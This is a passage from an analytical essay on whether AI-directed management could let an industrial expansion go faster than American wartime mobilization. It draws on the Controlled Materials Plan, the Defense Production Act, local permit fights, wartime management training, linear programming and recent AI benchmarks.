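| Alloy steel | 122% | 108% | 100% |
| Copper | 131% | 105% | 96% |
| Aluminium | 103% | 93% | 88% |

Agencies had reason to request more metal than they needed, because they expected their requests to be cut. But they then left part of their allotments unused. Landon-Lane and Rockoff take this as a sign that metal was no longer very scarce, since agencies would have used their full allotments if metal had still been hard to get.

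### Planning or a gold rush?

Most historians credit the Controlled Materials Plan with rescuing the mobilization. The most influential was Eliot Janeway, who pointed out in 1951 that munitions output had risen from just over $30 billion in 1942 to almost $60 billion in 1943. Alan Milward argued that without the plan there would not have been enough steel for landing craft. Cancian and colleagues likewise include central economic planning among the lessons of American mobilization.

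Rockoff once shared this view but changed his mind after he and Landon-Lane looked at monthly figures. The plan began on a trial basis in April 1943 and became compulsory in July, when munitions output was already at 86 per cent of its wartime peak. Output growth for most kinds of munitions sped up in January 1942 and slowed in late 1943 or 1944. Growth in ammunition output sped up again in February 1943, still before the plan started. Copper production peaked in June 1943 and aluminium in October, because orders fell, not because mills lacked capacity.

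They also tested whether the plan raised monthly growth, after allowing for the number of workers still unemployed. They found no statistically significant effect, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest one. Output per hour in the Maritime Commission's shipyards rose by about 12 per cent from when the plan became compulsory to when production peaked, and they attribute most of this rise to long production runs.

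Landon-Lane and Rockoff think that munitions came slowly at first because factories take time to build, and that profit coordinated much of the mobilization. They compare it to the California gold rush, since the government offered good prices and companies and workers rushed to earn them. After-tax corporate profits rose by about 40 per cent between 1939 and 1942. Alcoa, which critics had accused of expanding too slowly, tripled its production between 1941 and 1943 once government contracts offered substantial profits at little risk.

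This is a convincing case against the Controlled Materials Plan as the cause of wartime speed, but a much weaker one against state direction in general. The government placed enormous orders and banned car production at almost the same time in early 1942, so the timing does not show whether firms were responding to profit or compulsion. Metal may have become easier to get by mid-1943 partly because the Joint Chiefs had cut their programme, which was itself a planning decision. The government was also the main customer for munitions and had paid for many of the plants.

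The First World War suggests that the power to compel companies does not guarantee fast mobilization. Cancian and colleagues note that a 1916 law already allowed the president to force companies to fill defence orders, but most American equipment still arrived too late.

If Landon-Lane and Rockoff are right about build time, AI companies could approach wartime speed without a wartime planning board. But their account also implies that a much better board would not have produced many more weapons in 1942, so it gives little support to the idea that AI planning would make the expansion several times faster.

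### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. Officials revived the Controlled Materials Plan the next year, though at first they left civilian producers to compete for whatever metal remained. Congress soon let several parts of the law expire, including its controls on wages and prices. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes what is left:

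- Title I lets the president make companies accept certain government contracts and fill them before other orders. It also allows some control over how a scarce material is distributed in the civilian market, under stricter conditions.
- Title III allows loans, subsidies and promises to buy, so that companies expand production.
- Title VII includes powers to arrange voluntary agreements between companies.

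Title I of the Defense Production Act gives the government something close to the old ratings, but it is a less secure basis for a long expansion because most of the Act now depends on short extensions. Those provisions lapsed on 30 September 2025, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*, and Congress has since revived them for months at a time. The latest extension ends on 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). The same stopgap law bars the Pentagon from using its temporary funding to start making new items or to raise production rates above those of 2026.

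A House committee voted 41–0 in April to extend the Defense Production Act for five years. The bill would limit Title I to declared emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. As introduced, it would also cap control of a material's civilian distribution at one year, with a possible 180-day extension (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). President Trump has already declared an energy emergency, so the limit to emergencies might make little difference to power equipment. The time cap could matter more, since a large transformer can take longer than that to arrive.

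The Act has played only a small role in AI and chips. In 2023 President Biden used it to make developers of the largest AI models report on their training and safety tests, a requirement Trump revoked in 2025. Biden also made circuit boards and advanced chip packaging eligible for support, but the main American subsidies for chip plants come from a separate law, the CHIPS Act of 2022.

Grid equipment has received more attention. In April 2026 Trump issued a determination that allowed Title III support for transformers and other grid equipment, declaring the country's capacity to make them "dangerously limited" (White House, 2026). Biden had made a similar determination in 2022. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* points out that Trump issued determinations for gas, coal, oil and large energy projects at the same time, without saying which had priority. This resembles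 the problem of giving every contract an A-1 rating.

Congress provided $1 billion for the Defense Production Act in 2025, and the Energy Department has chosen to support mostly coal and gas projects. None of the projects listed in Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) would build a transformer factory. Up to $425 million is for upgrading 13 coal plants, up to $75 million for a coal export terminal and $42 million for a gas pipeline. A power-line project in Virginia and West Virginia would get up to $50 million, about a twelfth of these awards.

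Even the full $1 billion is tiny compared with private investment. TSMC alone plans to spend at least 60 times as much in 2026. The Pentagon has asked for $30.4 billion for the Act in 2027, but almost all of that depends on a separate budget bill.

Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, criticizes presidents of both parties for turning the law into a general tool for subsidizing favoured industries. The law could still do what ratings did for a few scarce products. For example, the March 2026 executive order that extended Title I powers to the Energy Department would let the department put domestic transformer orders ahead of exports. The Interior Department has prepared its own rules for rated energy orders, which are based on the Energy Department's and due to take effect on 4 December 2026 (Department of the Interior, *Interior Priorities and Allocation System*, 2026). If both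 departments rate energy orders, they would need to agree on whose come first.

AI companies cannot assume that state priority would favour them. An emergency order in October 2026 allowed a power distributor to move large customers onto back-up supplies to prevent blackouts (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). In wartime terms, data centres had a low priority rating. The White House had also removed data centres from its list of critical technologies in August, according to Tom's Hardware, though that does not by itself take away any support.

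### Permits and local votes

The federal government has made some permits easier to get. A 2024 law exempted many subsidized chip plants from federal environmental review. In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies on such reviews, and Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres. Congress also passed a law under which a developer that pays 125 per cent of the expected cost of a federal environmental review is entitled to a full review within a year, or a shorter assessment within six months.

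Many data centres on private land never needed a federal review, but they do need permission from a town or county, where the politics have moved against them. Voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject on 3 November 2026, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). CNBC counted 41 measures restricting construction, across 10 states. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents worried about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

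People organize ballot measures where opposition is already strong, so these places are not a random sample. The votes suggest that a developer cannot build wherever it likes. They are weaker evidence that the industry will run out of sites, because the country has thousands of other towns and counties. But the best sites are near spare power and existing lines, and losing even a few of those can add years to a project.

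Federal support does not settle local disputes either. The pipeline that received $42 million would carry gas 125 miles from Pennsylvania to New York, where state officials have opposed it. The project had been stalled for years before the award.

### How China directs industry

China has stronger means of overcoming such obstacles. The state owns urban land, the largest banks and the main grid companies. National plans name favoured industries, and local governments compete to attract them with land, cheap loans and quick permits. Tesla built its Shanghai factory under these conditions. Residents can protest, and sometimes stop a project, but they cannot force a public vote on a data centre.

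The clearest result is in electricity. China installed about 277 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024. If they average a seventh of their rated power, which is reasonable for solar, they would supply about 40 gigawatts. Utility Dive reports a forecast that American summer peak demand will grow by 224 gigawatts over ten years, or about 22 a year. Average supply isn't directly comparable to peak demand, but China is building at a pace that would ease the American power shortage.

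In this system, Beijing picks the industries, but companies and local governments decide most of the details. It therefore has little in common with the Controlled Materials Plan and looks more like Landon-Lane and Rockoff's gold rush, with the state providing land and credit. Like a gold rush, it is also wasteful. In November 2025, China's planning agency warned that more than 150 companies were making humanoid robots, many of them very similar. A country that wants robots quickly may be willing to accept duplicated factories.

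State direction has worked less well where the obstacle is a lack of knowledge. China has invested heavily in chipmaking for more than a decade, including through a national fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) set up in 2024, but ASML is still the only supplier of EUV machines.

### Can profit replace compulsion?

Shulman and Todd expect robots to be so profitable that nobody would need to force companies to make them. This argument works well for finance, because a rich AI company can pay suppliers in advance or guarantee purchases for ten years, which removes their fear that orders will stop. It can also start work before the final contract is ready, as the Army did.

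Profit can also do much of what a rating did. Suppose a year's delay would cost a data-centre developer $500 million, and an electricity company has a transformer arriving next month that it could manage without for two years. The developer could pay $20 million for the electricity company's place in the queue, and both would be better off. A rating would move the developer forward without compensating the electricity company, which would then have good reason to fight it.

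Prices also avoid the problem of too many orders holding the top priority grade. When too many companies want turbines, the price rises until some drop out. The higher price also gives manufacturers a reason to expand, though turbine makers have so far expanded slowly.

Neither method creates equipment that does not yet exist. The most that absolute priority can do at once is give a buyer everyone else's share:

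largest immediate gain = 1 ÷ the buyer's present share of output.

The government gained a great deal from state priority in 1942 because civilians were still using much of the metal, machinery and labour it wanted. AI companies would gain much less in markets where they mainly compete with one another. If they already took 60 per cent of the most advanced chips, priority over all other users could raise their supply by only two-thirds. If data centres took 20 per cent of new transformers, the same priority could give them up to five times as many.

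Higher prices would also hurt people who are not competing for AI equipment. During the war, rationing and price controls limited how far the rich could outbid everyone else for necessities. If data centres outbid households for electricity, household bills would rise, and bills are already one reason voters oppose data centres. Relying on profit to obtain electricity could therefore make it harder to get permission to build.

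A developer can try to buy that permission by paying for lower taxes or a public fund. In a town of 5,000 households, an offer worth $20,000 per household would cost $100 million, far less than the $500 million lost to a year's delay. Such an offer might change many votes, and a developer who fails can try another town. *AI 2027* goes further and assumes special economic zones, which a country or state might well create for enough revenue.

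Power lines and pipelines are harder to move than data centres. A line through ten counties may need approval in all ten, so each can hold out for a larger payment. Governments can force landowners along the route to sell through compulsory purchase, but landowners can still challenge this in court.

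## Whether AI would remove the organizational delays

Better management can do little about the delay when a landowner goes to court. Other organizational delays look easier for AI to remove, because people are only waiting for someone to finish a drawing, compare two bids or notice that an order is late. Forecasters who expect AI to beat wartime speed rely heavily on removing delays like these, but wartime managers had already removed many of them.

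### Counting the same delay twice

Suppose a factory takes 24 months to build in peacetime, of which 10 are organizational delay and 14 are physical, all on the critical path (the numbers are illustrative). Wartime methods such as letter contracts and government finance cut the organizational delay to 2 months, so the factory takes 16 months. If AI then removes those 2 months, the factory takes 14 months, which is only 1.14 times as fast as in the war.

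Building it five times faster than in the war, as *AI 2027* assumes for the conversion of industry, would mean finishing in 3.2 months. Even with no organizational delay at all, the physical steps would have to run 4.4 times faster. In general,

speed-up over the war = wartime build time ÷ (remaining organizational delay + physical delay ÷ speed-up of physical steps).

| Speed-up of physical steps | Build time without organizational delay | Compared with the war | Compared with peacetime |
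|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 months | 1.1x | 1.7x |
| 1.5x | 9.3 months | 1.7x | 2.6x |
| 2x | 7 months | 2.3x | 3.4x |
| 3x | 4.7 months | 3.4x | 5.1x |
| 4.4x | 3.2 months | 5x | 7.5x |

A wartime rate already includes the first 8 months of savings, so a forecaster who multiplies that rate by AI's advantage over an ordinary peacetime company counts those savings twice.

The example assumes that the war left very little organizational delay, which was truer of some projects than others. At Institute, West Virginia, rubber units were running seven months after construction began, so an AI manager probably could not have saved much time. But the rubber programme had already lost most of 1941 to indecision, and Willow Run lost time to design changes and probably to Ford's choice of tooling. Better management could have sped up those projects by much more than a factor of 1.14.

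A fivefold speedup would still be hard to reach. For organizational savings alone to achieve it, organizational delay would have to make up at least four-fifths of a project's wartime build time. That is believable for a project that officials shelved for years, but not for one that was already under construction.

### Shortening the physical steps

An advocate of fast expansion can accept all this and still expect a large gain over today. If AI saved as much time in peacetime as mobilization did in wartime, the hypothetical factory would take 14 months instead of 24. The gain would be larger for projects that now spend most of their time waiting for approvals, such as some grid connections. American chip plants, which take twice as long as Taiwanese ones to reach handover, would also benefit.

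Better design can also shorten physical work by eliminating steps, as it did for the Liberty ship. Avoiding one bad decision, such as the choice of machinery for the Army's shell plant at Mesquite, can save more time than making many routine decisions faster.

Working around the clock is the simplest way to speed up building. A site that runs one eight-hour shift on weekdays uses 40 of the 168 hours in a week. Continuous work would provide 4.2 times as many hours, but it would only speed up steps that stop when people go home. It would not speed up concrete curing or shipping by sea, which already continue through nights and weekends.

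Suppose 9 of the factory's 14 physical months are work that stops overnight, and the other 5 are curing, shipping and endurance tests. If continuous work tripled the pace of the overnight-limited part, it would take 3 months and the whole factory would take 8, half the wartime figure. The wartime figure already includes part of this gain, because many wartime builders, including the crews at Institute, worked nights. The median aircraft plant was already using about half of its possible hours.

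Davidson and Hadshar meet the same limit when they estimate how quickly robots could double in number. They calculate that a $100,000 robot that works day and night and is twice as productive as an average worker would earn back its cost in about five months. But for the number of robots to double that quickly, companies would have to build new factories in weeks instead of one to two years, which they call a fiftyfold speed-up. They expect this to be very expensive and probably to need new technology, so they lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about a year or less, because AI would do the office and engineering work that now makes up part of a robot's cost. That adjustment lowers the cost of a robot, but not necessarily the time it takes to build one.

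### What wartime management training achieved

Nobody can yet measure what AI managers would add to a wartime economy. The next best evidence comes from a government programme that improved management at some war contractors but lacked the staff to reach others.

The programme was called Training Within Industry. From 1940 to 1945 it offered free courses to firms with war contracts. Bianchi and Giorcelli (2021), in *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions*, traced all 11,575 firms that applied, which together had employed about 40 per cent of American manufacturing workers in 1939. Supervisors could take three courses of ten hours each, in groups of at most ten:

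- Job Instructions covered standard procedures, safety and how to train new workers.
- Job Relations covered how to motivate workers and settle disputes.
- Job Methods covered how to simplify tasks, plan production and keep smaller stocks.

None of this was advanced. The programme's director said its principles were already well accepted and the only new part was getting firms to use them.

About 48 per cent of the firms that applied never received training. Each instructor could teach only one course and worked in only one of 364 small districts, often briefly before returning to an ordinary job. Whether a firm got a course therefore depended largely on who was available nearby. Bianchi and Giorcelli checked that a firm's size, profits and location did not predict whether it would be trained, and that trained and untrained firms had followed the same trends over the previous five years.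 They then compared trained firms with untrained firms from the same county and industry that had applied at the same time.

| Gain over untrained applicants | Within a year of training | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 5.3% | 16% |
| Productivity | 6% | 27% |

(Productivity here means output relative to labour, capital and materials. The gain in sales peaked at 21.7 per cent in the eighth year.)

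Trained firms were also more likely to survive, with 90 per cent still in business after ten years, compared with 64 per cent of the others. Bianchi and Giorcelli's main estimates cover only firms that stayed open throughout, but they got similar results when they accounted for closures. In a comment that shares their paper's main title, *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions*, Lima, Moeller and colleagues (2023) reproduced the findings and found gains of similar size with different samples and statistical methods.

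Davidson and Hadshar's factor of three for better-run firms may partly reflect better equipment. The study helps check this because the training changed how firms were managed without giving them new machines, and trained firms ended up with about 1 per cent less capital than the others. The training raised productivity by a factor of 1.06 in the first year and 1.27 after ten years. If physical steps sped up by the same factors, the invented factory's 14 months would fall to 13.2 or 11.

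An AI system that helped run a firm all day should improve it more than ten hours of elementary teaching would. But more intensive help has not multiplied firms' sales either. Bianchi and Giorcelli compare the sales gains they found with those in two other studies, one of consultants in Indian textile firms and one of management training in Italy. The gains in those studies were at most six percentage points larger.

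Most of the productivity gain came years after the courses, as firms built on what they had learned, so it would contribute little to an expansion that has to finish in three years. AI might bring the gain sooner, because it could advise every supervisor in the country on the same day. The wartime programme was very short of teachers. It had 415 staff at its peak, and teaching one course to all the supervisors in a single firm could take weeks or months.

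The programme cannot explain the speed of the American mobilization. Only 8 per cent of the trained firms received a course before 1943, when aircraft output was already approaching its peak. Bianchi and Giorcelli also measured how firms performed, not how long they took to build plants. Some of the trained firms' extra sales may have been taken from other firms, which would not add to national output.

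Even so, the comparison is more relevant than most peacetime studies to whether AI could beat wartime speed. The untrained firms also had war contracts, so the difference between the two groups is roughly what better management added to firms that already had urgent orders. The gain shows that wartime urgency had not made these firms well managed. In 1939, stocks of materials and goods made up more than 80 per cent of their current assets, which Bianchi and Giorcelli take as a sign of poor planning.

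An AI manager would find fewer of the simple mistakes in today's firms that the wartime instructors corrected. After the war, the American occupation authorities took the instructors' courses to Japan, where the Job Methods course became the main inspiration for Toyota's practice of continuous improvement. Manufacturers around the world have since copied Toyota.

### Computing a production programme

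Even a well-run factory stops if its suppliers follow a different plan. Coordinating those plans was one of the slowest jobs of the war, and computers now do it extremely well.

The Army Air Forces started with a war plan that set out how many air units they wanted in each theatre. One office then worked out how many crews to train, while others worked out what aircraft, spare parts and bases were needed. George Dantzig, a mathematician who worked on this planning during the war, later wrote that a complete programme took about seven months to compute, even with the most careful scheduling. By then the war could easily have changed the objectives.

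Requirements often run in circles, which makes them tedious to compute by hand. Suppose the air force wants 1,000 pilots for combat, and every ten trainees need one instructor, who is also a newly trained pilot (the numbers are invented). The 1,000 pilots need 100 instructors, who need 10 more, who need 1 more, and so on:

total pilots = 1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.1) = about 1,111.

One such loop is easy to resolve, but a real programme had thousands of items, and changing one could change many of the others. The wartime planners avoided endless recalculation by putting the offices in a fixed order, so each could finish its part without waiting for a later one. But this also made it hard for a later office to send a problem back to an earlier one.

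In PHPSimplex's *Dantzig interview*, Dantzig compares running the air force to running the economy of a whole nation, with hundreds of thousands of people involved in planning and scheduling. After the war his colleagues challenged him to mechanize the work, which at the time meant desk calculators and IBM accounting equipment, according to INFORMS (2007), a professional society for operations research. His answer was linear programming, which finds the best plan that stays within every limit:

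maximize c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ

subject to aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + … + aᵢₙxₙ ≤ bᵢ for every resource i, with every x at least zero.

Each x is the amount of one activity, such as building a bomber or training a pilot, and c is how much the planner values a unit of it. The a's are the amounts of a resource that each activity uses, and b is the amount available. Wartime planners had followed ground rules instead. Dantzig and his colleague Marshall Wood reviewed thousands of wartime cases and showed that they could rewrite almost all of the rules in this form. A planner could now look for the best workable programme instead of settling for a consistent one.

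At first, the new method saved no time. In a 1947 test at the National Bureau of Standards, clerks with desk calculators needed about 120 person-days to find the cheapest adequate diet from 77 foods. The air force set up Project SCOOP to do such calculations by computer. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Analysts recall pioneering scientist*, the project's founders remembered how hard it had been for wartime planners to deploy large forces. An ordinary laptop now solves the diet problem almost instantly.

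A modern expansion would therefore start with an advantage over 1942, but most of it comes from software that companies already use, so that part doesn't count as a gain from AI over today's projects. Collecting accurate data for the calculations still takes time. Good data can make these calculations accurate. Binder reports that in 1945 the economist Wassily Leontief used tables of what industries buy from each other to project American steel requirements for 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points. But such tables take years to compile, and the government's most recent detailed ones cover 2017.

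AI could plausibly keep such tables up to date by reading orders, invoices and stock records, but firms would have to share them, and some would rather not. The plan would also be bad if customers inflated their requests, however good the calculation. Government agencies exaggerated their metal requirements in 1943, and TSMC today discounts what its customers say they need. An AI planner could catch some of the exaggeration by checking what is in a customer's warehouse, but only with the customer's permission.

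### What AI has sped up so far

Chip design offers some of the best recent evidence that AI can shorten engineering work. *‘This is how AI should be used’* (Roach, 2026) reports that OpenAI used its own models to help develop Jalapeño, a custom chip for running AI, in half the usual time. In November, *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026) reported a similar result at the chip company AMD, where the project fitted a year of development into less than five months, at least 2.4 times as fast. PPA combines a chip's power use, performance and area. OpenAI has also tested whether its models can design a processor core from a written specification.

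These are large gains in a difficult kind of engineering, but they are measured against normal development times, so some of the speed may come from the money and attention that both projects received. Chip design also suits AI unusually well. Software can simulate and evaluate a circuit, so an AI system can try thousands of versions without waiting for approvals or deliveries.

Designing a chip is only part of getting it into use. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a company needs 24 months to design a chip and 12 more to make the first batches, test them and reach volume production. Halving the design time cuts the total from 36 months to 24, so the project goes 1.5 times as fast. If the company only wants more of a chip it already makes, faster design saves no time.

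Better design can partly replace construction, though. If AMD took the whole 14 per cent as performance, the same number of chips would do 14 per cent more work. Without the better design, a chipmaker would need to produce about 14 per cent more chips, and a new plant takes years. Improving designs is probably the most useful thing AI engineers could do early in an expansion, when the number of factories is more or less fixed.

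Other evidence comes from AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how much the company's coding agents speed up its researchers. The figures below, from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), are estimates of how often the agents finished a task without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
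| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Progress was very fast, but success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

That unevenness matters on a critical path. If a project needs five of the longer tasks in a row, and each has an independent 35 per cent chance of success, an agent will finish all five unaided about once in 190 attempts. On average, someone will have to step in about three times. The agent still saves days if that person replies within minutes, but if each request waits for a weekly meeting, the project could lose more time than the agent saved.

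The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary commercial work. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

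Neither measure includes the time it takes to build something. A freelance project comes with a brief and the necessary files, and OpenAI's researchers choose what to give an agent. On a building site, much of a manager's job is finding out that something has gone wrong and persuading several companies to change their plans. An agent could score 100 per cent on both measures without having done any of this work, such as getting a late supplier to work through the weekend.

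Procurement and permit applications include a good deal of work that AI can already do, such as comparing quotations and drafting documents. The time saved depends on how much of the wait is spent drafting. If an applicant spends two months preparing a permit application and the agency takes ten to decide, instant drafting would cut the total from twelve months to ten. The agency could use AI to read the application faster, but it may also have to consult the public for a fixed period.

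AI could even make some queues longer by making paperwork cheaper. If each application for a grid connection were almost free, power developers would probably submit even more of them for projects they never build. Opponents of a project could use the same AI systems to write detailed objections, which officials would have to answer.

### Which delays AI could remove

People wait for different reasons, and more intelligence helps with only some of them.

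| Cause of delay | Typical example | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing labour | Nobody has finished the drawings | Do most of the work immediately |
| Missing information | A buyer doesn't know which supplier has spare capacity | Find out, if firms share their data |
| Missing authority | A county has not approved a power line | Prepare the case, but not make the decision |
| Missing trust | A supplier fears that orders will stop | Help draft a guarantee that someone else must fund |
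| Physical tests | Engineers don't know how long a robot joint will last | Design fewer and better tests |
| Tacit knowledge | A new chip plant keeps producing faulty chips | Learn from experts or by experiment |

AI could remove most of the delay in the first two rows if it becomes reliable enough to work without constant checking. These delays were a serious problem during the war, when both the airframe companies and the War Production Board were short of staff.

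Authority is different, because one person can withhold it for years or grant it in an afternoon. A government could remove most of the delay for routine permits by letting AI systems approve them, or it could insist that an official read every page. Better AI systems may make the first option more attractive, but someone with the legal power still has to choose it. A forecast of how fast an AI-directed expansion would go therefore has to include a prediction of what governments will allow.

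Trust in an AI system's decisions would take longer to establish. A company might let the system order office furniture but want its own engineers to check a $200 million order for machinery, since the wrong machines could delay it by years. The company would check less as the system built a good record. Building that record takes at least two years when decisions take two years to show results, although a system working on hundreds of projects would learn from all of them at once.

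Workers would also have to trust the system that directs them. Of the three wartime courses, Job Relations had the largest effect on sales, productivity and profitability. Bianchi and Giorcelli found that firms that took it had fewer strikes and were more likely to pay for good performance. The course on giving instructions also raised sales and productivity, but by less. Forecasts of AI-directed human labour focus on instructions. If the wartime pattern holds, a coach who treats workers well and listens to their complaints would be worth more than one who only teaches good technique. A system that watched workers through a headset all day might lose some of that benefit by making them resent it.

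### Knowledge that nobody has written down

In a debate in *Asterisk*, Lee argued that AI systems might lack tacit knowledge, which is what people know from experience but have never put into words. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, Lee thought the rest of humanity might need decades to get the plants running again. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as the settings that one machine needs to avoid a particular fault.

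Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AI systems on this knowledge, and that sufficiently intelligent systems could learn by experiment.

Lee's example is harsher than any expansion that people would actually attempt, because in a real one the experts would still be there. An AI system could watch them, read the records from their machines and ask them questions. A newcomer would have a harder problem, because most of those experts work for TSMC and a few other companies, which have no reason to help a rival. Cotra's first reply is therefore strongest for established chipmakers. It also points to an advantage over human staff, since a company could copy a trained AI system to ten new plants on the same day, while an experienced engineer can move to only one at a time. Cotra and Lee agree that more plants would be profitable, and Cotra expects most of the benefit to come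 from building them rather than from running each one faster.

A newcomer would have to rely more on Cotra's second reply, and experiments in a chip plant are slow. If a batch takes three months to pass through the plant, engineers who need the results of one batch to plan the next get four attempts a year. Suppose ordinary engineers would need twelve batches to make a process work, and a much better AI system would need four. The AI system would finish in one year instead of three, but it would spend nearly all of that year waiting for wafers. It could try many settings in each batch, which helps most when it already has some idea which settings matter.

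The interviewer, Clara Collier, also objected that although chip plants are valuable enough to justify training AI specifically for them, they depend on many suppliers whose work is less profitable to automate. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do most of that work. She compares them to language models, which learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time from very broad training. Robots may well manage this eventually, but in the early years of an expansion, a supplier of an obscure valve would probably depend on the people who already make it.

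American shipyards had to pass on this kind of knowledge quickly during the First World War. In 1917 the government wanted ten times as many shipyard workers and hired Charles Allen, a vocational instructor from Massachusetts, to train them. His four-step method (show, tell, do and check) later became the basis of Training Within Industry. It works for skills that an expert can demonstrate on request, such as riveting, and an AI coach with a camera could use it on an enormous scale. It works less well for rare faults, because a teacher has to wait for one to happen before showing anyone how to fix it.
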